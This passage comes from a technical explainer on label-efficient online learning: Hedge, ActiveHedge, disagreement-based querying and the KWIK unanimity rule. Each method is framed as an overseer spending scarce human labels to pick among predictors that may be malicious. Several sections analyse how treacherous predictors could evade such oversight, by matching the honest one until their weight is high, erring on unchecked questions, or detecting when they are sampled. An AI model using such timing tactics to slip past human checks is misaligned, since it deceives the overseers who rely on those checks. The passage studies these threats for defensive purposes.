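The estimate is therefore unbiased for any sequence, but its variance grows as q falls. For a predictor that makes 400 errors, the estimated total has a standard deviation of 60 at q = 0.1 and about 200 at q = 0.01, where the overseer sees about four errors and counts each as 100.

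This variance enters the proof at step 3. An estimated loss can now be as large as 1/q, and the average of its square can also reach 1/q, so the penalty per round rises from η²/8 to η²/(2q). The regret bound becomes ln N/η + nη/(2q), and with the best η it is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

The regret per question is √(2 ln N / m), which does not depend on n. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi compare m to a sample size. Precision depends on how many labels the overseer has, just as an opinion poll's precision depends on the number of respondents rather than the size of the country.

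With 100 predictors, guaranteeing 1% regret per question takes 2 × 4.605 / 0.0001, or about 92,000 labels. That is one label for every eleven questions in a stream of a million, and fewer than one per thousand in a stream of 100 million. For the 10,000 software changes, even labeling every change lowers this bound only to 3%. The 92,000 labels would cost $46 million at the oncologist's rate and about $7,700 at the price of the TikTok labels. Halving the target to 0.5% quadruples the number of labels. Adding predictors has a much smaller effect, since a million predictors would need only three times as many labels as a hundred.

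These figures apply to the average over many runs. For a single run, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound that holds with any chosen probability, but its constants are much larger. At 95% confidence, guaranteeing 1% regret takes about 5 million labels. Much of that increase probably comes from loose steps in the proof, but the 92,000 figure is still not a guarantee for any single run.

A variant called "lazy" saves computation by having the overseer draw one predictor and follow it until the next label arrives, without running the other 99 in between. The bound on average regret still holds if the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance. It does not cover a predictor that can tell when the overseer has picked it, which could err freely until the next label.

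### Why no cleverer rule can do much better

The lower bound has the same form. For some sequence, every method that buys m labels has an expected regret of at least

$$c\,n\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N-1)}{m}},$$

where c is a constant. Castro and colleagues quote it in this form from the 2005 paper.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's proof for two predictors shows why a limit on labels forces some regret. The predictors are again "always approve" and "always reject". A hidden fair coin flip determines whether the engineer leans towards approving or rejecting, and each label matches her leaning with probability 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. If γ is 1/(4√m), m labels are too few to identify the leaning reliably, and any method misidentifies it at least 28% of the time. Answering against her leaning raises the chance of a mistake by 2γ, so the regret over n questions is at least n × 2γ × 0.28 = 0.14·n/√m.

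The two bounds grow the same way with m, n and N, but their constants are far apart. For 1% regret, the two-predictor argument gives a lower bound of 196 labels and the upper bound is 92,000 labels for 100 predictors, so the worst-case number lies between them.

Nobody in this construction is malicious, and the labels are independent random draws. The best predictor is simply poor, wrong on almost half of the questions. Better predictors make the task easier. If the best one makes L* mistakes, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a regret bound of order

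$$\sqrt{\frac{n L^* \ln(Nn)}{m}} + \frac{n\ln(Nn)}{m}.$$

With a perfect predictor only the second term remains, and halving the target then doubles the number of labels instead of quadrupling it.

### What disagreement can still save

The coin-toss method requests labels even on questions where all the predictors agree. Those labels are wasted, because the update multiplies every weight by the same number whether the predictors are all right or all wrong. Each predictor's share of the total weight stays the same, so the overseer can skip labeling these questions without changing any later answer.

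Skipping unanimous questions can save many labels. They add nothing to the regret, because the overseer and the best predictor give the same answer. If the predictors dispute only a tenth of the questions, the overseer can run the method on that tenth alone. A regret of 1% over the whole stream then corresponds to 10% on the disputed part, so 921 labels are enough. This holds for any order of questions, provided the overseer knows roughly how many disputes to expect when it sets q and η.

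Asking only where predictors disagree saves no labels in the worst case. If the predictors include "always approve" and "always reject", they disagree about every question. One malicious predictor among 100 can have the same effect by contradicting the others on every question, since Hedge shrinks its weight but never removes it. To ignore such a predictor, the overseer has to consider how much weight is on each side, for example by varying the chance of asking with the size of the disagreement. Even methods that do this cannot beat the lower bound. Castro and colleagues point out that keeping the regret near √n in the worst case takes a number of labels proportional to n, and that deciding whether to ask by a plain coin toss is then optimal.

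Kumar and colleagues show what an overseer must assume to get larger savings on sequences that are not random. Their condition, ζ-compactness, is a version of the disagreement coefficient without probabilities. It requires that, for any group of predictors, the number of questions on which the group is not unanimous is at most ζ times the number disputed by its most divided pair. Cut-offs have ζ = 1, because the lowest and highest cut-offs in any group disagree on every question that the group disputes. In the earlier example of one perfect predictor and 99 with separate flaws, the full group disputes 99% of the questions and no pair disputes more than 2%, so ζ is about 50.

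If the best predictor errs on a fraction ε of n questions, the algorithm has regret of order √(εn ln N) + ln N and uses about ζεn labels, apart from logarithmic factors. For ε = 1%, the main term of the regret is a hundred times smaller than the bound for choosing about εn questions to label by coin toss. But the overseer must know all the predictions in advance and be able to move a few informative questions to the front of the queue, so the method suits a backlog of software changes better than a live stream.

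### A malicious majority

The regret bound holds for any number of malicious predictors, even 99 out of 100. Only step 1 of the Hedge proof involves an individual predictor, the best one. The others affect the bound only through ln N. If one predictor is honest and wrong on 1% of the questions, an overseer with 92,000 labels can expect to be wrong on at most 2%, even if the other 99 coordinate their answers. An unweighted majority vote would fail if 51 of them colluded.

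The theorem does not limit when the mistakes happen or how serious they are. A regret of 1% on a million questions is 10,000 extra mistakes, and these could all fall on the 10,000 questions that matter most.

Treacherous predictors can come close to doing this. Suppose 99 of them answer exactly as the honest one does for the first half of a million-question stream, then all begin to give wrong answers. At that point they hold 99% of the weight. At this budget η/q is 0.01, so each recorded error reduces a predictor's weight by only 1%, and the honest predictor holds half of the total only after about 460 recorded errors. Since the overseer checks one question in eleven, that takes about 5,000 questions, and on average the overseer answers about 85% of them wrong. In total, it gives roughly 5,000 wrong answers before the other 99 lose their influence, which is still well within the guarantee.

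A single wrong answer is even harder to catch, since it has a 91% chance of going unchecked, and the penalty is small if it is caught. An overseer who cannot tolerate even one wrong answer needs a stricter rule, such as answering only when all the surviving predictors agree.

### Asking before answering

All the methods from halving onwards use the label only after answering. When a question can wait, the overseer can ask the human first. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, study this arrangement. Their example is a platform that decides whether to flag posts as harmful and can send only a limited number of them to human reviewers. A "best-action query" reveals the best available answer before the overseer has to choose one.

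It would be natural to expect a modest gain. An overseer who asks about a tenth of the questions avoids about a tenth of its mistakes. Russo and colleagues found that the effect on regret is much larger. When the overseer sees labels only on the questions it asks about, the regret with m queries is at most

$$2\min\left\{ n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}},\; \frac{n^2\ln N}{m^2} \right\}.$$

The first expression has the same form as the bound for coin tossing. The second falls with the square of m. For a million questions and 100 predictors, the two arrangements compare as follows.

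| Labels | Regret bound, label after the answer | Regret bound, label before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 17,500 | 10,200 |
| 100,000 | 9,600 | 920 |
| 300,000 | 5,500 | 100 |

The reason is easiest to see for yes/no questions, where the human's answer is correct by definition. The overseer tosses the coin before answering. On heads it uses the human's answer, and on tails it uses Hedge with the same scaled losses as before.

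1. If Hedge had to answer every question itself, its expected mistakes would be at most (L* + ln N/η) / (1 − η/q). A fast learning rate makes the term ln N/η small, but it inflates L* by a percentage, through the divisor.
2. The coin hands a random fraction q of the questions to the human. This multiplies the overseer's expected mistakes by 1 − q.
3. Setting η = q² makes the divisor exactly 1 − q. The discount from the human's answers cancels the inflation, leaving at most L* + ln N/q² mistakes.

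Since q = m/n, the remaining regret is n² ln N/m². The factor of 2 in the theorem comes from keeping strictly to the budget, since independently requesting each label with probability q would meet it only on average.

The discount helps so much because regret compares the overseer with a predictor that gets no help from the human. The overseer can therefore do better than this benchmark on the questions it hands over, and it uses that advantage to learn faster. With 92,000 labels on a million questions, a recorded error now reduces a predictor's weight by about 9%, compared with 1% when the label comes after the answer.

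The gain requires a large label budget. The theorem requires at least about √(n ln n / 2) queries, or 2,600 for a million questions, and the second expression is smaller only when m is of order n^(2/3). With 100 predictors, that is about 13,000 labels. The number of labels needed for a fixed regret per question also grows with the square root of the number of questions. A regret of 1% per question takes about 30,000 labels for a million questions, but beyond roughly 9 million questions it takes more than the 92,000 that suffice when the label comes afterwards. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on regret of order n²/m², even when the losses are random draws.

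Sometimes the overseer eventually learns every right answer without using queries, for example because faulty software changes become apparent over time. Advance queries then help even more, and Russo and colleagues bound the regret by (n ln N)/m. For the 10,000 software changes, asking the engineer about 1,000 of them in advance would bring the bound to 46.

They prove all this for an "oblivious" adversary, one that fixes the entire sequence before the first question. That covers a predictor programmed to start giving bad answers on a certain date, but not one that tracks which questions reach the human and starts giving bad answers once its weight is high enough. For questions drawn at random, they also analyse a simpler method that spends the whole budget on the first m questions and then follows the predictor with the best record. An adversarial predictor could exploit this method by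 answering well until the labels ran out.

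## Letting the size of the disagreement set the chance of asking

If the overseer asks about every dispute, one predictor that always disagrees can force it to request every label. Castro and colleagues avoid this by asking with a probability that depends on how evenly the predictors split. An even split almost always leads to a query, while a lone dissenter rarely does.

ActiveHedge, Kumar and colleagues' method for a backlog of questions, gets labels for a few questions from anywhere in the queue and discards the predictors that do badly. It then goes through the remaining questions in order, asking for a label only when the remaining predictors disagree. Both methods keep the number of mistakes close to the number Hedge makes when it sees every label.

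### Lopsided splits with a perfect predictor

Suppose that one predictor is never wrong. The overseer answers with the majority of the surviving predictors and decides afterwards whether to buy the label. Let A be the share of survivors that answer "yes". Castro and colleagues set the chance of buying to

$$q = \frac{-1}{\log_2 \min(A,\, 1-A)},$$

and to zero if the survivors are unanimous. The minimum is simply the minority's share. The overseer always asks about an even split. It asks half the time if a quarter of the predictors dissent, and 15% of the time if one in a hundred does. The expected number of mistakes is still at most log₂ N, the limit for the halving algorithm with every label.

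The formula comes from a proof by induction on the length of the stream. We assume that the log₂ N limit holds for all shorter streams and any number of survivors, and consider the next question.

1. If the majority is right, the overseer makes no mistake. At most N predictors survive, so it can expect at most log₂ N mistakes later. Any value of q will do.
2. If the minority is right, the overseer makes a mistake. Call the minority's share a. With probability q the overseer buys the label, which leaves aN survivors and at most log₂(aN) expected later mistakes. Otherwise all N survive and the limit for the later questions is still log₂ N.
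3. The expected total in this case is at most 1 + q log₂(aN) + (1 − q) log₂ N, which equals log₂ N + 1 − q log₂(1/a).
4. That total is no more than log₂ N if q is at least 1/log₂(1/a), which is the formula above.

The overseer can't tell in advance which side is right, so it has to use the q required for the case where the minority is right. Castro and colleagues describe this q as the lowest chance of asking that preserves the worst-case limit.

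The saving is largest when each flawed predictor errs rarely. For example, a stream might have 100 questions, one perfect predictor, and 99 others that each make one mistake, all on different questions. An overseer who asks about every dispute requests 99 labels. One who uses the formula requests about 15 and still answers every question correctly, because the single predictor that disagrees with the rest is always wrong.

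Castro and colleagues also give a version that randomises its answers when the split is fairly even. Its expected number of mistakes is at most log₄ N, half the limit above, and no method can guarantee fewer when N is a power of two. But it asks twice as often about lopsided splits, and every time if at least a quarter of the surviving predictors disagree with the majority.

### One honest predictor against 1,023

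Under this rule, the chance of asking depends only on the size of the split. When one predictor disagrees with the other 1,023, the minority's share is 1/1,024 and the chance of asking is 1/10, whether that predictor is a faulty one among good ones or an honest one among bad ones.

Suppose that only the honest predictor rejects a series of dangerous software changes, and the other 1,023 predictors approve them all. The overseer follows the majority and approves. After each answer it has a one in ten chance of asking the engineer, and the first label it gets eliminates all 1,023. On average, the overseer gives ten wrong answers before this happens, and in about one run in eight it gives more than 20. If it can decide at random whether to ask before it answers, the average falls only to nine.

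Ten is also log₂ 1,024, so this example exactly meets the theorem's bound. An overseer who asked about every dispute would have exposed the 1,023 on the first question, using one label. The variable rule also uses one label, but later, so here it saves no labels and adds nine wrong answers. The rule makes sense if labels are scarce and mistakes are all about equally serious, but it is a poor choice for an overseer who fears that a single approval could be catastrophic and that most of its predictors might be bad.

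The randomised version asks a human one time in five here and gives five wrong answers on average. Adding more bad predictors increases the number of wrong answers only slowly. With a million of them, the original rule would give about 20.

### Keeping Hedge's regret bound

If even the best predictor sometimes errs, the overseer needs weights instead of a list of survivors. A now stands for the share of the total weight behind "yes", and the overseer answers "yes" with probability A, as in Hedge. It buys the label with probability

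$$q = \min\left(4A(1-A) + \frac{\eta}{3},\; 1\right)$$

and, if it does, multiplies the weight of each wrong predictor by e^(−η/q). Castro and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most ln N/η + nη/8. This is exactly the bound for Hedge with all n labels.

Letting the size of the disagreement set the chance of asking does not weaken the bound as a coin with a fixed bias does, because the errors introduced by a skipped label are small when nearly all the weight is on one side. An approximate version of the argument for one question shows where 4A(1 − A) comes from.

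1. Let x be the share of the weight behind the wrong answer, so the overseer errs with probability x.
2. On average over the coin toss, the logarithm of the total weight changes by q ln(1 − x + xe^(−η/q)). For small η this is close to −ηx + η²x(1 − x)/(2q).
3. Hedge's proof charges mistakes against the fall in total weight. After division by η, the first term covers the chance of a mistake, x, and the second leaves ηx(1 − x)/(2q) uncovered.
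4. With every label, Hedge's bound allows η/8 per question to go uncovered. Keeping to the same allowance requires q to be at least 4x(1 − x).
5. The product x(1 − x) is the same whichever side is wrong, so the overseer can calculate it from A without knowing the answer.

The extra η/3 makes up for the terms that the approximation drops. For 100 predictors and 10,000 questions, η is about 0.061, and the two rules compare as follows.

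| Minority's share | Chance of asking, perfect predictor | Chance of asking, general rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 50% | 77% |
| 1/10 | 30% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 6% |
| 1/1,024 | 10% | 2.4% |
| none | 0% | 2% |

The 2% in the last row is avoidable, because the exact minimum in the theorem is zero when predictions are unanimous. The formula with η/3 is a convenient upper estimate of that minimum. Castro and colleagues report that, in numerical experiments, using the exact minimum changed the number of labels by at most a constant factor at this kind of learning rate.

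The malicious predictor that contradicts 99 good ones now does little harm. It starts with 1% of the weight, so the chance of asking starts at about 6% and soon drops towards 2% as recorded errors reduce that weight. Over 10,000 questions, the overseer requests about 200 labels, compared with 10,000 if it asks about every dispute for as long as the malicious predictor keeps any weight. But if two equally accurate predictors always contradict each other, their weights stay close to even, the chance of asking stays near 100%, and the overseer saves almost no labels.

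An honest predictor facing 1,023 wrong ones fares worse than before, because a finite learning rate η doesn't eliminate a predictor at its first recorded error. Each wrong answer lowers the logarithm of a predictor's weight by η on average, since the human is asked with probability q and the penalty is then η/q. Asking rarely therefore doesn't slow the recovery on average, but it makes the timing less predictable. With 1,024 predictors and 10,000 questions, η is about 0.074, and the overseer gives a little over 90 wrong answers before the honest predictor has nearly all the weight.

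### When the square-root label bound applies

The regret bound holds for any sequence, so the number of labels has to depend on the sequence. Castro and colleagues bound it for the case in which one predictor stands out. In every round, whatever has happened so far, each rival's chance of error must exceed the best predictor's by at least a margin Δ. The expected number of labels is then at most

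$$\frac{50}{\eta\Delta^2}\left(\ln N + \ln\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}\right) + 3\eta n + 1.$$

The first term covers an opening period in which the overseer is still finding the best predictor, and the proof counts every question in that period as a label. Afterwards the best predictor has almost all the weight, and the chance of asking is at most 4η/3. The learning rate η that minimises the regret bound shrinks like 1/√n, so both terms grow like √n, and the total is of order √n/Δ², ignoring logarithms. A more general version of the theorem lets the best predictor start badly, as long as its average lead reaches Δ early enough.

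The constants are too large for the bound to guarantee a saving on streams of ordinary length. With 50,000 questions and 225 predictors, η is 0.029. If Δ = 0.5, the bound is about 81,000 labels, more than the number of questions. It drops below 50,000 only if Δ is more than about 0.65, which means that every rival must be wrong on at least 65% of the questions. Reversing such a predictor's answers would make it right on at least 65% of them. For a more realistic margin of 0.1, the bound guarantees a saving only after about 150 million questions.

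The evidence for a saving at ordinary sizes comes from simulation. Castro and colleagues simulated 50,000 questions and 225 predictors in 500 independent runs. Each question was a random number between 0 and 1, and each predictor answered "yes" to numbers above its own cut-off. The correct answer was more likely to be "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, but close to 0.5 the two were almost equally likely. Even the best predictor was wrong on 37.5% of the questions in the noisier of two settings and on about 26% in the other.

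The overseer's regret was slightly higher than when it saw every label, and in both settings it was far below the guaranteed limit of 368 at this size. Judging by the scale of the published graphs, Castro and colleagues needed roughly 8,000 labels at most, or 16% of the stream, and clearly fewer in the less noisy setting. The appendix prints the formula for q with η/3 subtracted instead of added. This is probably a misprint, since subtracting it would make the chance of asking negative whenever the predictors agreed.

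The label bound can't explain this result. Neighbouring cut-offs are only 1/224 apart, and in the noisier setting the best predictor beats its neighbour by about 0.00001. The bound assumes that near-ties require many labels because the overseer takes a long time to tell which predictor is better. But nearly equal cut-offs also give the same answer to nearly every question, so the weight usually falls on one answer even if the overseer never learns which cut-off is better. An overseer with several good predictors that rarely differ could reasonably hope for a similar saving, though no theorem here guarantees it.

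In the simulation, regret per question also fell with the number of labels at the best known rates for active learners that may choose their questions freely, although the overseer had no information about the noise. In the noisier setting, cutting regret per question to a tenth takes about ten times as many labels at that rate, and about 32 times as many at the passive rate. Castro and colleagues point out that their regret bounds are too loose to explain rates this fast.

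### Compactness

The number of labels that ActiveHedge needs depends on the compactness ζ, the largest ratio between the questions that a group of predictors disputes and those that its most divided pair disputes. To calculate it, put M questions in the rows of a table and N predictors in the columns. For any group V of predictors, let POC(V), the "points of contention", be the questions on which at least two members of V differ. The compactness of the table is

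$$\zeta = \max_{V}\; \frac{|\mathrm{POC}(V)|}{\max_{j,j' \in V} |\mathrm{POC}(\{j,j'\})|}.$$

Two small tables, with 1 for "yes", have very different values.

$$\text{triangular: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{identity: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the triangular table, the four predictors disagree on questions 2, 3 and 4. The first and last predictors alone disagree on the same three questions, so the ratio is 3/3 = 1, the lowest possible value. The ratio is 1 for any group of such predictors and any size of table, because each predictor is a cut-off on an ordered list.

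In the identity table, each predictor outputs "yes" on one question, different for each predictor, and "no" on the rest. As a group, the four predictors disagree on all four questions, but any two of them disagree on only two, so the ratio is 2. With M questions and M predictors, it is M/2. This is a hard case because the overseer learns about one predictor from a typical label and almost nothing about the rest.

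If the overseer draws questions at random from the table, the disagreement coefficient θ is at most 2ζ.

Checking every group of predictors would take far too long even for N = 100. Kumar and colleagues instead take each pair of predictors, form the group of predictors no further from either member than the two are from each other, and calculate the ratio for that group. The largest ratio lies between ζ/3 and ζ. Tripling it gives an upper bound on ζ, which is enough to run the algorithm but raises the number of labels it may need.

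### The two phases of ActiveHedge

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the method with a queue for vaccination. Each of two vaccines causes a mild allergic reaction in some people, depending on their variant of a single gene. The gene is unknown, so each of thousands of candidates serves as a predictor. An expensive test reveals a reaction immediately instead of months later. A company moves a few people with informative genes to the front of the queue and tests them, then vaccinates everyone else in the original order. A reaction in someone moved to the front counts as a mistake like any other.

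For a backlog of software changes, the phase at the front of the queue, which Kumar and colleagues call the burn-in, works as follows.

1. Start with all N predictors as candidates, and find every question on which at least two candidates differ.
2. Draw k of these questions at random from anywhere in the backlog. Answer each by Hedge, buy its label and update the weights.
3. Drop every candidate whose error rate on the k draws is above a threshold.
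4. Find the questions that the remaining candidates still dispute, adjust the threshold and repeat.

With high probability, each batch keeps the best predictor and halves the maximum distance from it that any remaining candidate can have. If the best predictor is wrong on a fraction ε of the questions, then after about log₂(1/(10εζ)) batches, all remaining candidates differ from it on at most 10εM questions.

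The overseer then takes the remaining questions in their original order. If all the candidates agree, it gives their answer without buying a label. If they differ, it uses Hedge to choose an answer, buys the label and updates the weights. It drops no more candidates.

The limits on labels and regret follow from the state of the candidates after the burn-in. Any two of them differ on at most 20εM questions, so by the definition of compactness the whole group disputes at most 20ζεM. That is the limit on labels in the main phase. On questions where the candidates agree, the overseer gives the same answer as the best predictor and adds no regret. On all the others it uses Hedge with the label, so the total regret is at most

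$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon M\ln N} + \ln N.$$

Both limits hold together in a single run with whatever probability below 1 the overseer chooses, whereas the bound of Castro and colleagues applies only to the average over runs.

The number of labels depends heavily on how good the best predictor is. If it makes 400 mistakes on 10,000 software changes, the main phase can use up to 8,000 labels, even with ζ = 1. If it makes only ten mistakes, the limit is 200 labels and the regret is at most about 14. The theorem also requires 10εζ to be at most 1, so for a table with ζ = 50, it doesn't apply if the best predictor is wrong on more than 0.2% of the questions.

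### Why the overseer must see later questions early

Without the burn-in, an opponent who controls the order could put all the informative questions at the end, when few cases are left to apply the answers to. The stream of steadily falling risk scores has the same effect without an opponent, whereas a random draw from the whole backlog would often eliminate a large part of the remaining cut-offs.

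Kumar and colleagues also appeal to the lower bound for a fixed label budget. They calculate that, without an early look, any method needs at least a constant times M/ε labels to guarantee Hedge's regret, which is no better than labelling everything. This is less convincing than the argument about order, because the lower bound is proved using predictors that are wrong about half the time, while the theorem for ActiveHedge covers only predictors wrong on at most a tenth of the questions.

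A short burn-in goes a long way. If the overseer may move only B questions forward, the total number of labels is of order

$$B + \frac{M}{2^{B/\zeta}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Each additional batch of about ζ questions, times a logarithm, halves the number of disputes left in the queue. In a compact table that is a small intrusion on the order. With ζ = M/2 it amounts to reading most of the backlog early.

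### What the experiments tested

Kumar and colleagues ran ActiveHedge on artificial data with 10,000 questions and 100 predictors, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They used random linear classifiers, cut-offs in ten dimensions, and a table like the identity matrix, in which exactly one predictor said "yes" to each question. ActiveHedge needed labels for less than 10% of the questions in every case, and the burn-in took up less than 2% of them. For the linear classifiers and cut-offs, it was about as accurate as Hedge, and it made fewer mistakes and used fewer labels than the method that asks with a fixed chance.

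It also did well on the identity-like table, where ζ is about 50 and the theorem's guarantee is weak. Kumar and colleagues explain that each predictor accounts for about 1% of the disputes, so dropping a predictor also settles the questions on which only it disagreed.

The burn-in in these experiments was much shorter than the one in the theorem. The theorem sets the batch size at

$$k = 192\,\zeta\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{\rho}\log_2\frac{1}{10\varepsilon\zeta}\right),$$

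where ρ is the permitted chance of failure. Take the easiest table, with ζ = 1, and suppose that the best of 100 predictors makes ten mistakes. For 95% confidence, k is 1,823 and the theorem asks for seven batches, or about 12,800 draws from a backlog of 10,000 questions. Some draws repeat earlier ones and cost no label, but even a single batch is nine times as long as the 200 questions that make up 2% of the backlog. On the identity-like table, with ζ = 50, a single batch would be about 73,000 draws, or forty times as many.

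In the experiments, Kumar and colleagues supplied upper estimates of ζ and ε and set the other parameters optimally. The results therefore suggest that the constant 192 is very pessimistic, at least for predictors like these. They don't show how short a burn-in can safely be on a new backlog, and one that is too short may drop the best predictor without any sign.

### Related methods

Other researchers had already tied the chance of asking to the models' predictions. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) did so for streams in any order, to choose among already trained models rather than train a new one. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection*, dropped the assumption that one model is best everywhere, and their method learns which model to trust for each kind of question. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images,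 it matched the accuracy of the strongest competing method for less than 10% of the label cost. The method could help an overseer whose predictors are each accurate on a different part of the software.

The budget can also be far smaller than any theorem above would allow. Goebel, Solow and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors*, consider a vineyard manager who must predict how much cold the vines can stand and can take only two to five measurements a season. They run Hedge on a set of existing prediction models and measure disagreement by the weighted variance of the predictions. For yes/no questions this variance is A(1 − A), the quantity Castro and colleagues use. An earlier method used the largest gap between any two predictions, which a single outlier can inflate even if it has almost no weight.

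With so few labels, the manager has to decide each day whether to measure now or wait for a more informative day. Goebel and colleagues divide the season into as many equal parts as there are labels and use one label in each. Weather records from past years, which need no labels, show how much disagreement to expect later in each part. In tests on a crop simulator and real data from several grape varieties, the method beat evenly spaced measurements and earlier methods that ignored past seasons. But it updates the weights without dividing by the chance of asking, so the regret bound of Castro and colleagues doesn't apply.

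*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) applies similar ideas to training a system that passes each question to one of several experts. Its labels are the costs of using each expert. Standard training needs every expert's cost for all T training questions. In the realizable case, the number of costs the budgeted version needs grows roughly as √T, with a factor that depends on a generalised disagreement coefficient.

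### Predictors that react to the overseer

When Hedge receives every label, it tolerates predictors that change their behaviour in response to events. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on this, because the predictors it constructs depend on the inputs from earlier rounds. Under Castro and colleagues' rule, predictors can also react to whether the overseer asked for the last label.

Their published proof appears to assume that asking a human doesn't affect the predictors' later errors. A slightly weaker guarantee needs no such assumption. The calculation of q treats each question separately and works for any weights that earlier questions may have produced. Summing over the questions shows that the overseer's expected mistakes exceed those of any one predictor, chosen in advance, by at most (ln N)/η + nη/8. This holds even if the other predictors have seen every earlier coin toss, as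 long as they commit to their answers before the next one. An overseer cares about this comparison when the predictor chosen in advance is the honest one.

The label bound is more fragile because it requires the best predictor's margin to hold regardless of what has happened so far. A treacherous predictor can keep that margin at zero for any length of time by matching the best predictor.

ActiveHedge rules out reactions because the overseer has every prediction before it requests the first label. This is realistic if the overseer can run all the models on the backlog and store their answers, but not if the models answer live.

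If the candidates could change their answers after the burn-in and the honest predictor were still among them, the regret bound would still hold. The overseer could accept a wrong answer without a label only if the honest predictor also gave that answer, and it would use Hedge with the label on every disputed question. However, the limit of 20ζεM labels would no longer hold, because it depends on how often the candidates differed in the stored table. A single treacherous candidate could contradict the others on every remaining question, and the overseer would request a label each time because it removes no candidates after the burn-in.

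## Answering only when the surviving predictors are unanimous

Under Castro and colleagues' first rule, an overseer with one honest predictor and 1,023 bad ones gives ten wrong answers on average before a label exposes the bad ones. If a wrong answer leads to a bad software change, the company may be able to reverse it the next morning, but not if the change destroys its only backups.

When mistakes can be irreparable, average regret can fall while the danger grows. With 100 predictors, Hedge's bound allows 152 extra mistakes over 10,000 questions and 1,517 over a million, so the average per question falls from 1.5% to 0.15%. If each extra mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an overseer that makes as many as the bound allows has a 22% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 questions, and about a one in four million chance over a million. Plaut and colleagues therefore set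 a stricter goal, which is that the total extra risk from letting the system answer in the human's place should go to zero as the number of questions grows.

### The unanimity rule

When one predictor is perfect, CAL meets this goal if the overseer queries before answering, as in the four-predictor example. The overseer gives the surviving predictors' answer when they are unanimous, and otherwise asks the human and passes on the reply. With N predictors, this unanimity rule makes no mistakes and asks the human for at most N − 1 labels.

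The perfect predictor always survives, so a unanimous answer is right. When the survivors disagree, the overseer asks the human and gives the human's answer. Each such label deletes at least one predictor. After N − 1 deletions only the perfect predictor is left, so the overseer asks the human at most N − 1 times.

The proof depends only on the perfect predictor's behaviour. The other 99 may know the rule, coordinate their answers, react to every past query and even see the perfect predictor's answer before giving their own. The overseer makes no random choices for them to exploit.

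The unanimity rule does much better than Hedge when predictors are treacherous. In the earlier example, 99 predictors turned bad halfway through a million questions, and an overseer using Hedge with 92,000 labels gave about 5,000 wrong answers. Under the unanimity rule, the overseer asks for a label on the first question the 99 get wrong, because the perfect predictor disagrees with them, and that label eliminates them all. If they turn bad one at a time, the overseer may need 99 labels but still gives no wrong answers. (Whether hostile predictors can force all 99 is a separate question.) The limit of 99 labels holds for a stream of any length, so at the oncologist's rate the engineer's company would pay at most $49,500, whether it has 10,000 changes to review or 10 million.

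Like CAL, though, the rule can lose its guarantee if the engineer gives even one careless answer or if no predictor is perfect.

### The KWIK model

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced KWIK, a general model of learning built around this behaviour, in *Knows What It Knows*. They had reinforcement learning in mind, in which a program learns by trial and error and its choices affect what it sees next. Such a program has to separate the situations it can already predict from those it still needs to explore.

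A KWIK learner starts with a class H of possible rules, one of which is true, a target accuracy ε, and a permitted chance of failure δ. An opponent chooses the true rule and then every question. For each question, the learner either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know" and sees the label. It must meet two conditions.

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run is within ε of the truth. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure.
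- The number of times it outputs "I don't know" stays below a fixed bound, however long the run. Ideally, the bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class.

The unanimity rule, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm, satisfies both conditions with a bound of |H| − 1. They illustrate it with a bar with n regular customers. One, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised outcomes might have to see them all. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the unanimity rule needs at most 89 labels.

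Some infinite classes need few labels too. Suppose each of d features has an unknown price, and an item's label is the total price of its features. If an item with features (1, 1, 1) has label 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) has label 1, then an item with features (0, 1, 1) must have label 2. Every price list that fits the first two labels gives this answer, so the learner can predict it without asking. It needs at most d labels, because each one it asks for reveals a total that the earlier ones didn't determine.

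### When the human's answers vary

The engineer might approve a borderline change on 70% of days and reject it on the others. No predictor can match every such label, so Li and colleagues let each one predict a probability and count it as accurate if it is within ε of her true probability. This guarantee is weaker than the previous one, because an overseer who knows the probability exactly and answers "yes" still contradicts her 30% of the time.

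Estimating even one probability takes many labels. To get within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the learner needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) independent answers to the same question. For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 185 answers.

Comparing predictors is more expensive still. For two predictors, one of which is always within ε/4 of the truth, the method works as follows.

1. If the two probabilities differ by at most ε, predict the midpoint. It is within 3ε/4 of the truth.
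2. If they differ by more, ask the human. Count the label as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and add the squared difference between prediction and label to each predictor's running total.
3. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such queries, delete the predictor with the larger total.

At the same accuracy and confidence, this takes about 3,300 labels. If the engineer never varied, one label would be enough. For k predictors, the number of labels grows like (k/ε²) ln(k/δ). With 100 predictors, this expression is about 76,000, not counting a constant factor that Li and colleagues don't specify.

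In return, one odd label no longer eliminates a good predictor. The method also copes with predictors that turn treacherous, because the totals include only disputed questions. If a predictor agrees with the honest one for a year and then starts to err, the year of agreement doesn't count in its favor.

### Why large classes need so many labels

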